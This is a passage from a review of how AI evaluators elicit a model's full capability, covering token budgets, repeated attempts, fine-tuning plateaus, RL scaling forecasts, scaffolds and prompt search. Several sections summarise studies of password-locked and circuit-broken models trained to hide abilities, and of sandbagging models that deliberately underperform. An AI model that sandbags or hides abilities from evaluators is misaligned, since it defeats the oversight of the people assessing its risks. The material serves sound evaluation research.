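The time a task takes a person helps predict how many tokens a model needs to solve it. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any model used in a successful run, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

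Testing with a small token budget can also greatly underestimate a model's time horizon, which AISI defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the leading models on AISI's short cyber tasks, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

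The horizon still grew more slowly than the budget, lengthening about sevenfold with 20 times as many tokens. Based on the relationship between tokens and human time, it should have grown at least 20-fold if tokens had been the only limit. That relationship covers only tasks that some model solved, so it can't be used to predict the effect of more tokens on the rest.

AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising. The check depends on having tasks that require a wide range of token budgets. If a test had no tasks that required between 1 million and 10 million tokens, the model's reach would appear to stop rising at 1 million and then rise again near 10 million.

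### Curves made by cutting runs short

Most of these curves plot long runs cut off at smaller budgets. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) objects to reading such curves as the best performance available at each cost. Greenblatt was discussing curves from METR's data with Toby Ord, who had noticed that some time horizons at first grew as roughly the fifth power of spending. Greenblatt replied that an agent may leave an essential part of a task until its budget has nearly run out. Its run then scores badly when cut off at any smaller budget, although the agent might have worked faster if the tester had asked it to. Ord accepted that the curves do not show the best performance at each cost.

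This makes the left side of a curve too low and its slope too steep, so an evaluator who extends the curve will tend to overestimate headroom. AISI's time horizons also come from truncated runs. The 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens may be sound, but the 2-hour horizon at 2.5 million may be too low, because an agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have done better.

In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR (2026) states that one long run can stand in for separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects. METR considers it unclear how much expectations affect behaviour in practice. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robots, includes a similar caution about its own curves.

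METR has also directly tested the effect of raising the token limit. In a February post on the coding scaffolds Claude Code and Codex, METR (2026) plotted the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code against tokens used, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The curve had not clearly flattened at the 8-million-token limit, which suggested that a larger budget would help. But when METR repeated the measurement with a limit of 32 million, the preliminary result barely changed.

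The software had told the agent how many tokens remained. METR had warned that an agent with too small a budget might submit much of its work just before the limit, which makes a curve rise at the end. That could explain why the curve was still rising, although METR did not establish the cause. The test covered one model and one set of tasks, but extending the curve would clearly have overestimated that model's headroom. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that the gains it found on cyber tasks may not occur on all software tasks.

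### One long run or several shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs take the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
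| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, ten short runs did much better than one long run. On the three tool-use benchmarks, one long run did better until each of the ten short runs had roughly half a million to 3 million tokens. The advantage of short runs was smaller in newer models. At the largest budget on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run. The short runs were truncated long runs, so the table may understate how well short runs perform.

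*When Agents Slow Down* found a similar changeover with a different measure. Four coding agents worked on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, with up to 100 million tokens per session. The study rates each agent's best solution so far in Elo points. Independent attempts gain 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so when a session's slope is steeper than that, continuing it raises the rating more than starting afresh.

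Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget. Their gains then shrank, and with all problems combined, every agent was gaining less than 400 at the largest budgets. An agent that gains 200 points from a session ten times as long does only about as well as it would with three independent sessions of the original length. An evaluator who extended the early part of such a curve in a straight line would overestimate later gains. The strongest human contestants kept improving for days on programming contests where the agents' scores had leveled off, so the problems still left room for improvement.

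The point where the slope falls to 400 is a guide to how long each session should be. On a packing problem, the researchers used it to split 100 million tokens into three sessions. The best of the three was 264 Elo points better than one long session, which it would beat about 82% of the time, and 355 points better than the best of ten short sessions, which it would beat about 89% of the time.

METR also saw longer runs and extra attempts behave differently on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by joelbkr, reports that METR staff expected the gains from extra attempts to level off, but the gains continued as the staff collected more data. Single runs typically did level off on a logarithmic time axis. Because agents can see their scores on these tasks, joelbkr notes, a simple scaffold could remove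 the difference by starting fresh attempts one after another and keeping the best. The curve for one long run may therefore flatten because the scaffold doesn't start new attempts.

### Forecasting the second half of a 12-hour run

The best evidence for extending a serial curve comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's research group Seed. It contains 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. Five models each made three 12-hour runs on every task, with feedback on the work they submitted. The horizontal axis of its curves is elapsed time instead of tokens.

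Progress on individual tasks was irregular, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps. But the average over all 134 tasks was smooth and closely followed the logistic curve that evaluators also use to estimate a ceiling for repeated attempts. The fit improved steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks.

They explain the shape by treating each task as a network of parts, in which finished parts help the model complete related ones. If every finished part helps every unfinished part equally, the finished share x follows

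dx/du = β·x·(1 − x), where u = ln(t/t_mid)

Here t is the elapsed time, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half its ceiling, and β sets the steepness. Progress is slow at first because few parts are in place to help, and slow at the end because few remain to be added. Solving the equation gives the logistic curve. Jorgensen and colleagues' account also produces a smooth average, but from tasks that become solvable at different budgets. A good fit to the average can't show which explanation is right.

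The researchers then fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest. For all five models, the typical error was below one point on a 100-point scale. These are real forecasts for the same models, but they extend the run to less than twice the 6.5 hours used for fitting. AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is more than four doublings.

The fits also leave the ceiling uncertain. Over the full runs, the logistic curve had a typical error of 0.39 points, and three other S-shaped curves had errors of 0.40. A straight line on a logarithmic axis did worse, at 0.72 points, partly because it has only two adjustable constants instead of three. *EdgeBench* also reports good fits to runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, but it fitted the curve to the whole period, so it did not test whether the first few hours could have predicted the third day.

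## Whether fine-tuning curves stop at the model's real limit

Unlike repeated attempts and longer runs, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Evaluators can plot the score against the number of training steps, examples or trainable parameters. A common reading is that a fast rise to a plateau means the training brought out an ability the model already had, while a slow climb means it taught a new one. On this reading, the plateau after a fast rise marks the full extent of the hidden ability, so an evaluator could treat it as the model's limit.

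### Released and taught ability

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) examines whether training raises the likelihood of behaviours the model could already reach or expands the set of behaviours it can reach. The type of training does not determine which of these happens. Good demonstrations can teach a model solutions it would never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviours more frequent, as Yue and colleagues argue.

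The distinction matters for headroom because releasing an existing ability and teaching a new one require different resources. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to release an ability the model already has, using little data or computation. Teaching a new ability requires more information, and the resources needed are easier to predict.

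The curves for eliciting an existing skill and teaching a new one can look alike. Both may start from the same score and rise with more data, and the speed of the rise can mislead in either direction. A model may improve quickly at first only because it is learning the answer format. A newly taught skill can also appear suddenly. Suppose a task requires 100 separate concepts, and each training example covers one at random. The model will need about 520 examples, on average, to see them all. If it cannot do the task until then, its score will stay flat for hundreds of examples and then jump.

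Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs during training. They call this the excess description length:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, measured in bits as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 four-option questions. Its loss starts at 2 bits per question, the loss from guessing, and ends at 0.2 bits. If the loss drops to 0.2 bits right after the first example, the EDL is 1.8 bits. If it falls in a straight line throughout training, the EDL is about 9,000 bits.

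*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability the model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach much of a model's maximum performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model had already learned about the task.

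EDL still depends on the training method, since a different learning rate can change both the losses during training and the final loss. It also measures only what the training achieved, so if a run stalls before it reaches a hidden ability, its EDL does not reflect that ability.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Checking whether a plateau lies at the model's limit requires a model whose limit is known. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and compared the resulting scores with those the locked models got when given the password. The main experiments used models with about seven billion parameters.

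| Task | Good demonstrations needed | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Often one for most of the gain | Close to the password score |
| Mathematics | Often one for most of the gain | Close to the password score |
| Explaining errors in code | Few | Well below the password score |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | A few hundred for most of the gain | Close to the password score |

Multiple-choice questions may need more examples because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

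On the code-explanation task, the curve flattened well below the known ceiling. The researchers had produced the hidden behaviour with reinforcement learning, but they fine-tuned the locked model on reference explanations, which it probably could not imitate well. When they instead used demonstrations from the model that had supplied the hidden behaviour, fine-tuning came very close to the ceiling on every task. An evaluator would not normally have such demonstrations, because they must come from a model that already shows the ability.

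Poor demonstrations also caused a low plateau. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong. The models surpassed Llama 7B but often remained far below their password scores, however many demonstrations they received. The researchers note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The same problem will arise whenever a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people or models demonstrating the task.

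Training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored the model's performance in the other areas. This usually worked even when each area had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked was much less effective.

### When reinforcement learning finds nothing to reward

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without demonstrations, using only a check of whether each answer was correct. In one method, expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems once each. The researchers then trained it on the 64 best answers and repeated the process 50 times.

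The starting level matters because it affects how many correct answers the model can train on in the first round. A model that solves 10% of the problems produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. A model that solves 1% produces about six, and randomly chosen wrong answers fill the other 58 places.

On programming and code explanation, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance if the locked model's weak behaviour was good enough to begin with. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which can hardly solve such problems. When the locked model had learned to output random tokens, reinforcement learning made no progress. An evaluator would have seen a flat curve near zero and could not have told this model from one without the ability. Starting with demonstrations of middling quality often helped, and the model then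 reached a high score in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone.

### Plateaus that another method exceeded

The way the evaluator fine-tunes can also cause a low plateau. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied models that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) because the prompt told them to and gave them an incentive. They compared fine-tuning all the weights with their own method, which adjusts only the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) whose links to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms.

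The table gives the average MMLU score over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model and method | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, all weights | 68.1% ± 9.4 | 69.9% ± 1.8 | 67.9% ± 3.3 |
| Mistral-24B, selected heads | 71.4% ± 2.8 | 72.2% ± 0.7 | 72.7% ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, all weights | 63.6% ± 19.3 | 66.0% ± 13.1 | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
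| Qwen3-32B, selected heads | 70.3% ± 1.3 | 69.8% ± 2.7 | 71.5% ± 0.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral-24B levelled off at 68% to 70%, while the other method reached almost 73%. Sixteen multiple-choice questions can hardly have taught the model much general knowledge, so the difference was probably existing ability that ordinary fine-tuning did not elicit.

With Qwen3-32B, the new method levelled off too early. Its score stayed around 70% to 71%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 73.8% with 16 demonstrations. Switching off the selected heads and putting five solved examples in the prompt gave 76.5% without any training. Variation between runs makes these curves even harder to interpret. With four demonstrations, a single run of ordinary fine-tuning could easily have scored 20 points above or below the average.

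Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models that Hofstätter and colleagues had built with hidden abilities for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Some were ordinary password-locked models. Others had also undergone circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. Each type had one version built on a Mistral base model and another built on a Mistral model trained to follow instructions.

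| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

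On the password-locked base model, ordinary fine-tuning reached less than half the score that a few examples in the prompt produced. An evaluator who relied on the fine-tuning result would have concluded that the model did little better than guessing. Too few demonstrations may explain part of the shortfall, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed several hundred for multiple-choice questions.

No method was best on all four models. Examples in the prompt worked well on the password-locked models but failed on the circuit-broken base model, where ordinary fine-tuning succeeded. None of the methods worked well on the circuit-broken, instruction-trained model, where the best result was 12 points below the same method's score on the password-locked version. Circuit breaking may have damaged some of the ability as well as hiding it, so this gap does not measure how much ability the methods failed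 to recover.

### Training a handful of parameters

Evaluators can also vary how many of the model's parameters they train. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fine-tunes small, randomly chosen sets of parameters in models with millions or billions of them, and measures how much of the performance gap between the pre-trained and fully fine-tuned models this closes. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%.

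A logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. This held across tasks, model families and model sizes, including reasoning models. For example, if the curve were logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters, with 50% recovery at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, training 1,000 parameters would recover about 81%.

Such quick recovery suggests that the model already had most of the ability before fine-tuning, and the paper proposes using the relationship to distinguish ability that fine-tuning releases from ability that it teaches. But the curve's ceiling is the score after full fine-tuning, and the studies of hidden ability show that this score can be below the model's real limit. Suppose a pre-trained model scores 20% and full fine-tuning raises its score to 60%. A score of 58% then counts as 95% recovery. If a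 better training method could raise the same model's score to 80%, 58% would count as only 63% recovery.

### Predicting the end of a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning can continue for much longer than fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, so a forecast of where it will end is more valuable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to training runs on mathematics problems, in a study that used over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Their formula is

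R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the average success rate on problems held back from training, and C is the amount of computation. This is the logistic curve that evaluators also fit to repeated attempts, except that it starts from the initial success rate R₀ instead of zero. A is the curve's ceiling, C_mid is its midpoint, and B is its steepness.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with eight billion parameters and extended it to 100,000. For the larger Llama-4 Scout, they extended a fit from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The later measurements closely followed both forecasts. Using three repeated runs, they estimated the ceiling's margin of error at ±2 percentage points. That margin reflects the variation between runs of the same method. The forecasts reached only two to three times the GPU-hours used for the fits.

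*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at a scale most projects cannot afford. Several research groups therefore use a simpler formula, in which the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. This example uses invented numbers: a starting rate of 25%, a ceiling of 61%, a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2.

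| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line through the first three results |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| 4,000 | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| 16,000 | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| 32,000 | 60.4% | 75.4% |

The first three results fit both formulas exactly, but their forecasts differ by 6 points after one more doubling and by 15 after two. Short-range forecasts have worked better in real runs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, both formulas fitted the measured range very well, and their forecasts for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the measured computation. Forecasts for coding and planning were less consistent because the training was noisier.

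### How a changed recipe moves the ceiling

The fitted ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. That improvement was more than four times the margin of error between repeated runs. The program that generated the answers and the one that updated the weights had been calculating slightly different probabilities, which disrupted the training, so the first ceiling was partly due to rounding errors. An evaluator could have forecast the first run accurately and still underestimated the model by nine points.

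Other changes also raised the fitted ceiling, including larger batches of problems and an increase in the answer length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. Longer answers slowed progress at first, so a short comparison would have favoured the recipe with the lower ceiling.

After combining their best choices into one recipe, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time. Most of these changes, including returning to less precise arithmetic, made little difference to the smaller model's ceiling. A plateau that persists through many such changes is better evidence of a limit than one from a single recipe. But these were all variations on one approach, and the researchers do not claim to have found the best possible recipe.

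Their forecasts also apply mainly to problems like those used in training. With small batches, the success rate on held-back problems kept improving while scores on separate benchmarks stagnated. Tests for dangerous capabilities will often resemble the separate benchmarks more than the training problems, so an evaluator would need to check the forecast on the dangerous task itself.

### From hidden abilities to ordinary ones

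Ordinary models have no password score, so when OpenAI's extra cybersecurity training barely improved gpt-oss, nobody could check whether the plateau was at the model's real limit. The experiments on hidden abilities help in such cases only if ordinary abilities respond similarly to training.

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why results from locked models may not carry over to ordinary ones. A locked model has learned a simple rule about when to perform well, while an ordinary model may fail to show an ability for more complicated reasons. The researchers had also trained the hidden behaviour specifically, which may have made it easier to recover. Reinforcement learning also had an advantage because the locked model's weak behaviour was already an attempt to imitate the strong one, which gave training something to improve, while an ordinary model might never make a useful attempt.

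The way the researchers hide an ability affects how much data it takes to recover it. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data as models locked by later fine-tuning. They all recovered eventually and still needed few demonstrations in total.

Because of these differences, the successes are weaker evidence about ordinary models than the failures are. The quick recoveries may depend on how recently and simply the researchers had hidden the ability. But if a fine-tuning curve can flatten below the level of an ability that researchers deliberately made accessible, evaluators have no reason to assume that an ordinary model's curve won't flatten too early as well. Even the password score is only a lower bound, since further training or better tools might raise the same model's score.

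Training on a single example can bring out untapped capability even in ordinary models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained several models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, which prompting did not do reliably. The same training sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, which made it a poor test for sandbagging.

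The effect may depend on model size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models on written reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 29 examples recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion models improved slightly or got worse, even though their loss on held-out examples fell. An evaluator who tested only a small model would have expected almost no untapped capability in the large one.

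## What skilled labour, scaffolds and prompt search add

Evaluators can count training steps, attempts and tokens, but much of elicitation is people reading failed runs, then rewriting prompts, adding tools or rebuilding the scaffold. A curve that measures this work in hours, the obvious unit, depends on who did the work and what they already knew, so even a smooth curve may reflect the team more than the model.

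### Why an hour of work is not like an attempt

Hours of engineering work vary in how much they improve results, unlike independent attempts at a task, which all have the same chance of success. An experienced engineer may fix in an afternoon a problem that a newcomer would not find in a month. Improvements also come in steps, and a team can spend weeks on ideas that add nothing. Once somebody publishes a trick, everyone else can copy it with almost no effort.

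Suppose a model solves 20% of a test, and three fixes to its scaffold would each add 20 percentage points. Teams look for all three at once and find them at random times, after 10, 40 and 160 hours on average.

| Hours of work | Average over many teams | One team, which finds the fixes after 15, 30 and 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 20% |
| 20 | 48% | 40% |
| 40 | 57% | 60% |
| 80 | 65% | 60% |
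| 160 | 72% | 60% |
| 320 | 77% | 80% |

The average rises by eight or nine points with each of the first few doublings, much like the curves for attempts and tokens. The single team makes no progress between hour 30 and hour 200, and an evaluator could easily mistake that plateau for the model's limit. If every team worked twice as fast, the average curve would move left by one doubling, even though the model had not changed. If someone published all three fixes, a new team could reach 80% almost immediately.

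There is some evidence of such steps in automatic prompt search. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), a program that rewrote prompts for a task called Web of Lies did significantly better when it could choose among five rewrites each time. Checking a single rewrite before accepting it brought no significant gain. In this setup, the benefit came mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt.

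### Gains measured in training compute

Five points on one test may be harder to gain than ten on another. In 2023, Epoch AI proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which evaluators calculate in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement, such as a new tool or prompt.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the second score.
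4. Divide the two, so that the gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on these tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

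Most of the enhancements that Epoch AI surveyed had a gain above five, but gains varied greatly between tests. One combination of cleaner training data and majority voting had a gain of over 2,000 on two mathematics tests, while the lower bound on two broader science tests was six. Epoch AI took its data from other papers and did not estimate the human labour each enhancement required, so the gain measures the size of an improvement but not how much work the next one will take.

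### What a year of scaffold work added to GPT-4

In its 2024 study of GPT-4, METR compared agents on 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming, server repairs and research questions. The scaffolds roughly followed a year of METR's own development work.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
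| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

The simple scaffold could only run commands and Python code. The best one added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also generated eight possible actions at every step and chose among them with a reward model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR's own improvements added much less. These differences may be overestimates, because METR favoured tasks of medium difficulty and spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model.

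Work on a scaffold can lower the score. METR's versions of two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than its simple scaffold with the same model. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a labour curve rises steadily like pass@k, which an extra attempt can never reduce.

### InterCode-CTF from 40% to 95%

Other teams found far larger gains on a different test than the eight points from a year of work, which look like saturation. That test, InterCode-CTF, was introduced in *InterCode* (2023) and consists of 100 security puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for high school students. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares earlier results with those of its own team at Palisade Research.

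| Team | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode, 2023 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | 24 of 81 | 30% |
| EnIGMA, September 2024 | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade Research, December 2024 | 81 of 85 | 95% |

These results do not form an effort curve, because the teams used different models and different subsets of the tasks. InterCode used GPT-4, and Google DeepMind used an early Gemini model. Palisade Research allowed five attempts per task and left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Counting those 15 as failures would reduce its score to 81%.

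Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with InterCode's original strategy, which allows a fair comparison for one model.

| Agent, using only GPT-4o | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode's original strategy | 1 | 26 |
| InterCode's original strategy | 10 | 43 |
| Palisade Research's best design | 5 | 79 |

Extending the curve for repeated attempts would have predicted the last result poorly. Brown and colleagues fitted an exponentiated power law to such curves. If that law is drawn through the first two results, it reaches 79 only at about 100,000 attempts per task, whereas the better agent reached 79 with five.

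The changes were simple. The team let the agent see its full history, gave it more turns and installed the tools it had tried to use. A planning step and a setting that enforced valid output formats also helped. The team thought the most important change was making the model write down its reasoning before each action. Removing most of the other changes one at a time reduced the number of solved tasks by three to eight each time. A more complex method that explored several solutions in parallel did no better.

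Part of the score may come from memorised solutions. The agents sometimes submitted the solution to an unrelated task, and an agent told to answer without solving the tasks got nine right. Turtayev and colleagues could not rule out that the model had seen some of the puzzles in training, though they believe the improvement is genuine.

### Crowdsourced elicitation

Petrov and Volkov (2025), two members of the same group, then tried opening the work to outsiders. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* describes two hacking competitions in March 2025 in which AI agents competed against human teams, with AI prizes totalling $7,500. In the first event, four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Developers spent about 500 hours on one of these four agents and 17 hours on another. A third was Anthropic's ready-made Claude Code with a suitable prompt.

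The curve would be flat from 17 to 500 hours if scores were plotted against hours of work. But several agents score 19 out of 20, so we can't tell from this test what the extra work achieved. The 17 hours of work also built on two existing agents, EnIGMA and Claude Code, so that number leaves out most of the labour behind the result.

The second event, a week later, had 62 harder and more varied challenges. The 500-hour agent solved 20 of them and Palisade Research's Claude Code agent solved five. Petrov and Volkov explain that their scaffold could not interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. An evaluator who saw only the Claude Code agent's score would have attributed the scaffold's limitation to the model.

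Competitions reduce this risk because different teams overlook different things. In the invented example with three fixes, a single team has a 22% chance of finding the hardest fix within 40 hours. With ten independent teams, the chance that at least one finds it is 92%. Real teams read the same papers and copy the same tools, so the benefit will be smaller.

### When a program does the searching

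When a program searches for improvements, evaluators can again measure effort in natural units, such as trials or computing time. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let an open-weight model improve its own agent without outside help. Eight hours on one advanced chip, which cost under $36, raised performance on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to the starting point. Revising the prompt after each failure worked better than repeating the attempt. Wei and colleagues recommend that risk assessments, at a minimum, increase the number of attempts and turns until the score levels off, and that they include evidence that it has.

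*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general program for improving prompts, also called GEPA. It runs a system on a few tasks, then has a language model read the records and feedback and rewrite one of the system's prompts. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set. Later rewrites can start from any prompt that is among the best on at least one task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task.

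On six tests, the prompt search method GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2%. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, it raised the average from 45.2% to 54.9% using about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per test. Reinforcement learning on the same model reached 48.9% after 24,000 runs.

The point where the gains stop depends on the search strategy. On four of the tests, GEPA gained 12 points, while a version of it that always rewrote the best prompt so far gained only six. In one search, that version found a single improvement and spent the rest of its budget failing to refine it, so the resulting plateau would not have been evidence of the model's limit.

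Agrawal and colleagues also measured how well optimised prompts transfer to another model. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points without further search, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from a search on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Prompt search has added much less on standard question-and-answer tests. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%, and two optimisers that tried 13 and 16 combinations reached only 66.3%. OpenAI's o3 Mini, which already reasons before answering, gained 2.3 points from its best prompt, while the smallest model gained 12.6. Even so, choosing the best prompt for each model changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks. The flat curve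 shows only that these optimisers found little more on these tests, and a new tool or scaffold could still raise scores.

### Overfitting to the tuning tasks

A prompt-search program keeps the prompts that score best on its tuning tasks, so the curve of those scores tends to exaggerate progress. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used one such program, GEPA, on an agent built with GPT-5.4. They scored the agent's reports from 0 to 1 for correct answers and sound citations, and used 24 validation tasks to choose among prompts.

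| Runs used when GEPA found the prompt | Score on the 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 (original prompt) | 0.672 |
| 60 | 0.725 |
| 90 | 0.795 |
| 120 | 0.867 |
| 156 | 0.874 |
| 186 | 0.805 |
| 216 | 0.840 |

Scores stopped improving after 156 of the 240 runs, and the last two prompts were longer and worse. On 500 new tasks that shared no topics with the tuning tasks, the best prompt raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain of 0.079 is about 39% of the 0.202 gain on the validation tasks.

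Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated score to choosing the best of several noisy scores on a small set of tasks. For example, if seven equally good prompts each had a 50% chance of solving each of 24 tasks, the best of them would score about 64% on average. They do not blame memorisation because, although nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers copied from the training questions, these answers did not raise the score even on those questions. A hand-written version of the rules that GEPA had discovered achieved most of the real gain, so the effort spent on the search is a poor guide to the effort needed to use its results.

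Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a smaller gap across 17 optimised prompts, which gained an average of 7.9 points on validation tasks and 5.2 on new ones. In a separate check, showing the optimiser the test questions raised the score from 73.4% to 95.3%. Optimisation can also lower scores. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt.

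Small changes in the total can also hide successes on individual tasks. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's tests, GPT-4o-mini solved 17 of 42 instruction-following tasks with the original prompt and 19 with the optimised one. It gained six tasks and lost four, so someone who could try both prompts and recognise a success would have solved 23.

### One model in two scaffolds

A scaffold can limit a model in ways that a curve for repeated attempts does not show. On InterCode-CTF, the original strategy showed the model only its last five actions and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters. Palisade Research gave its agent the full history, with up to 3,500 characters per result. This was one of the changes that together raised the number of tasks GPT-4o solved from 43 to 79. An evaluator who kept the original strategy could have run many more attempts without learning how much a longer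 history would help.

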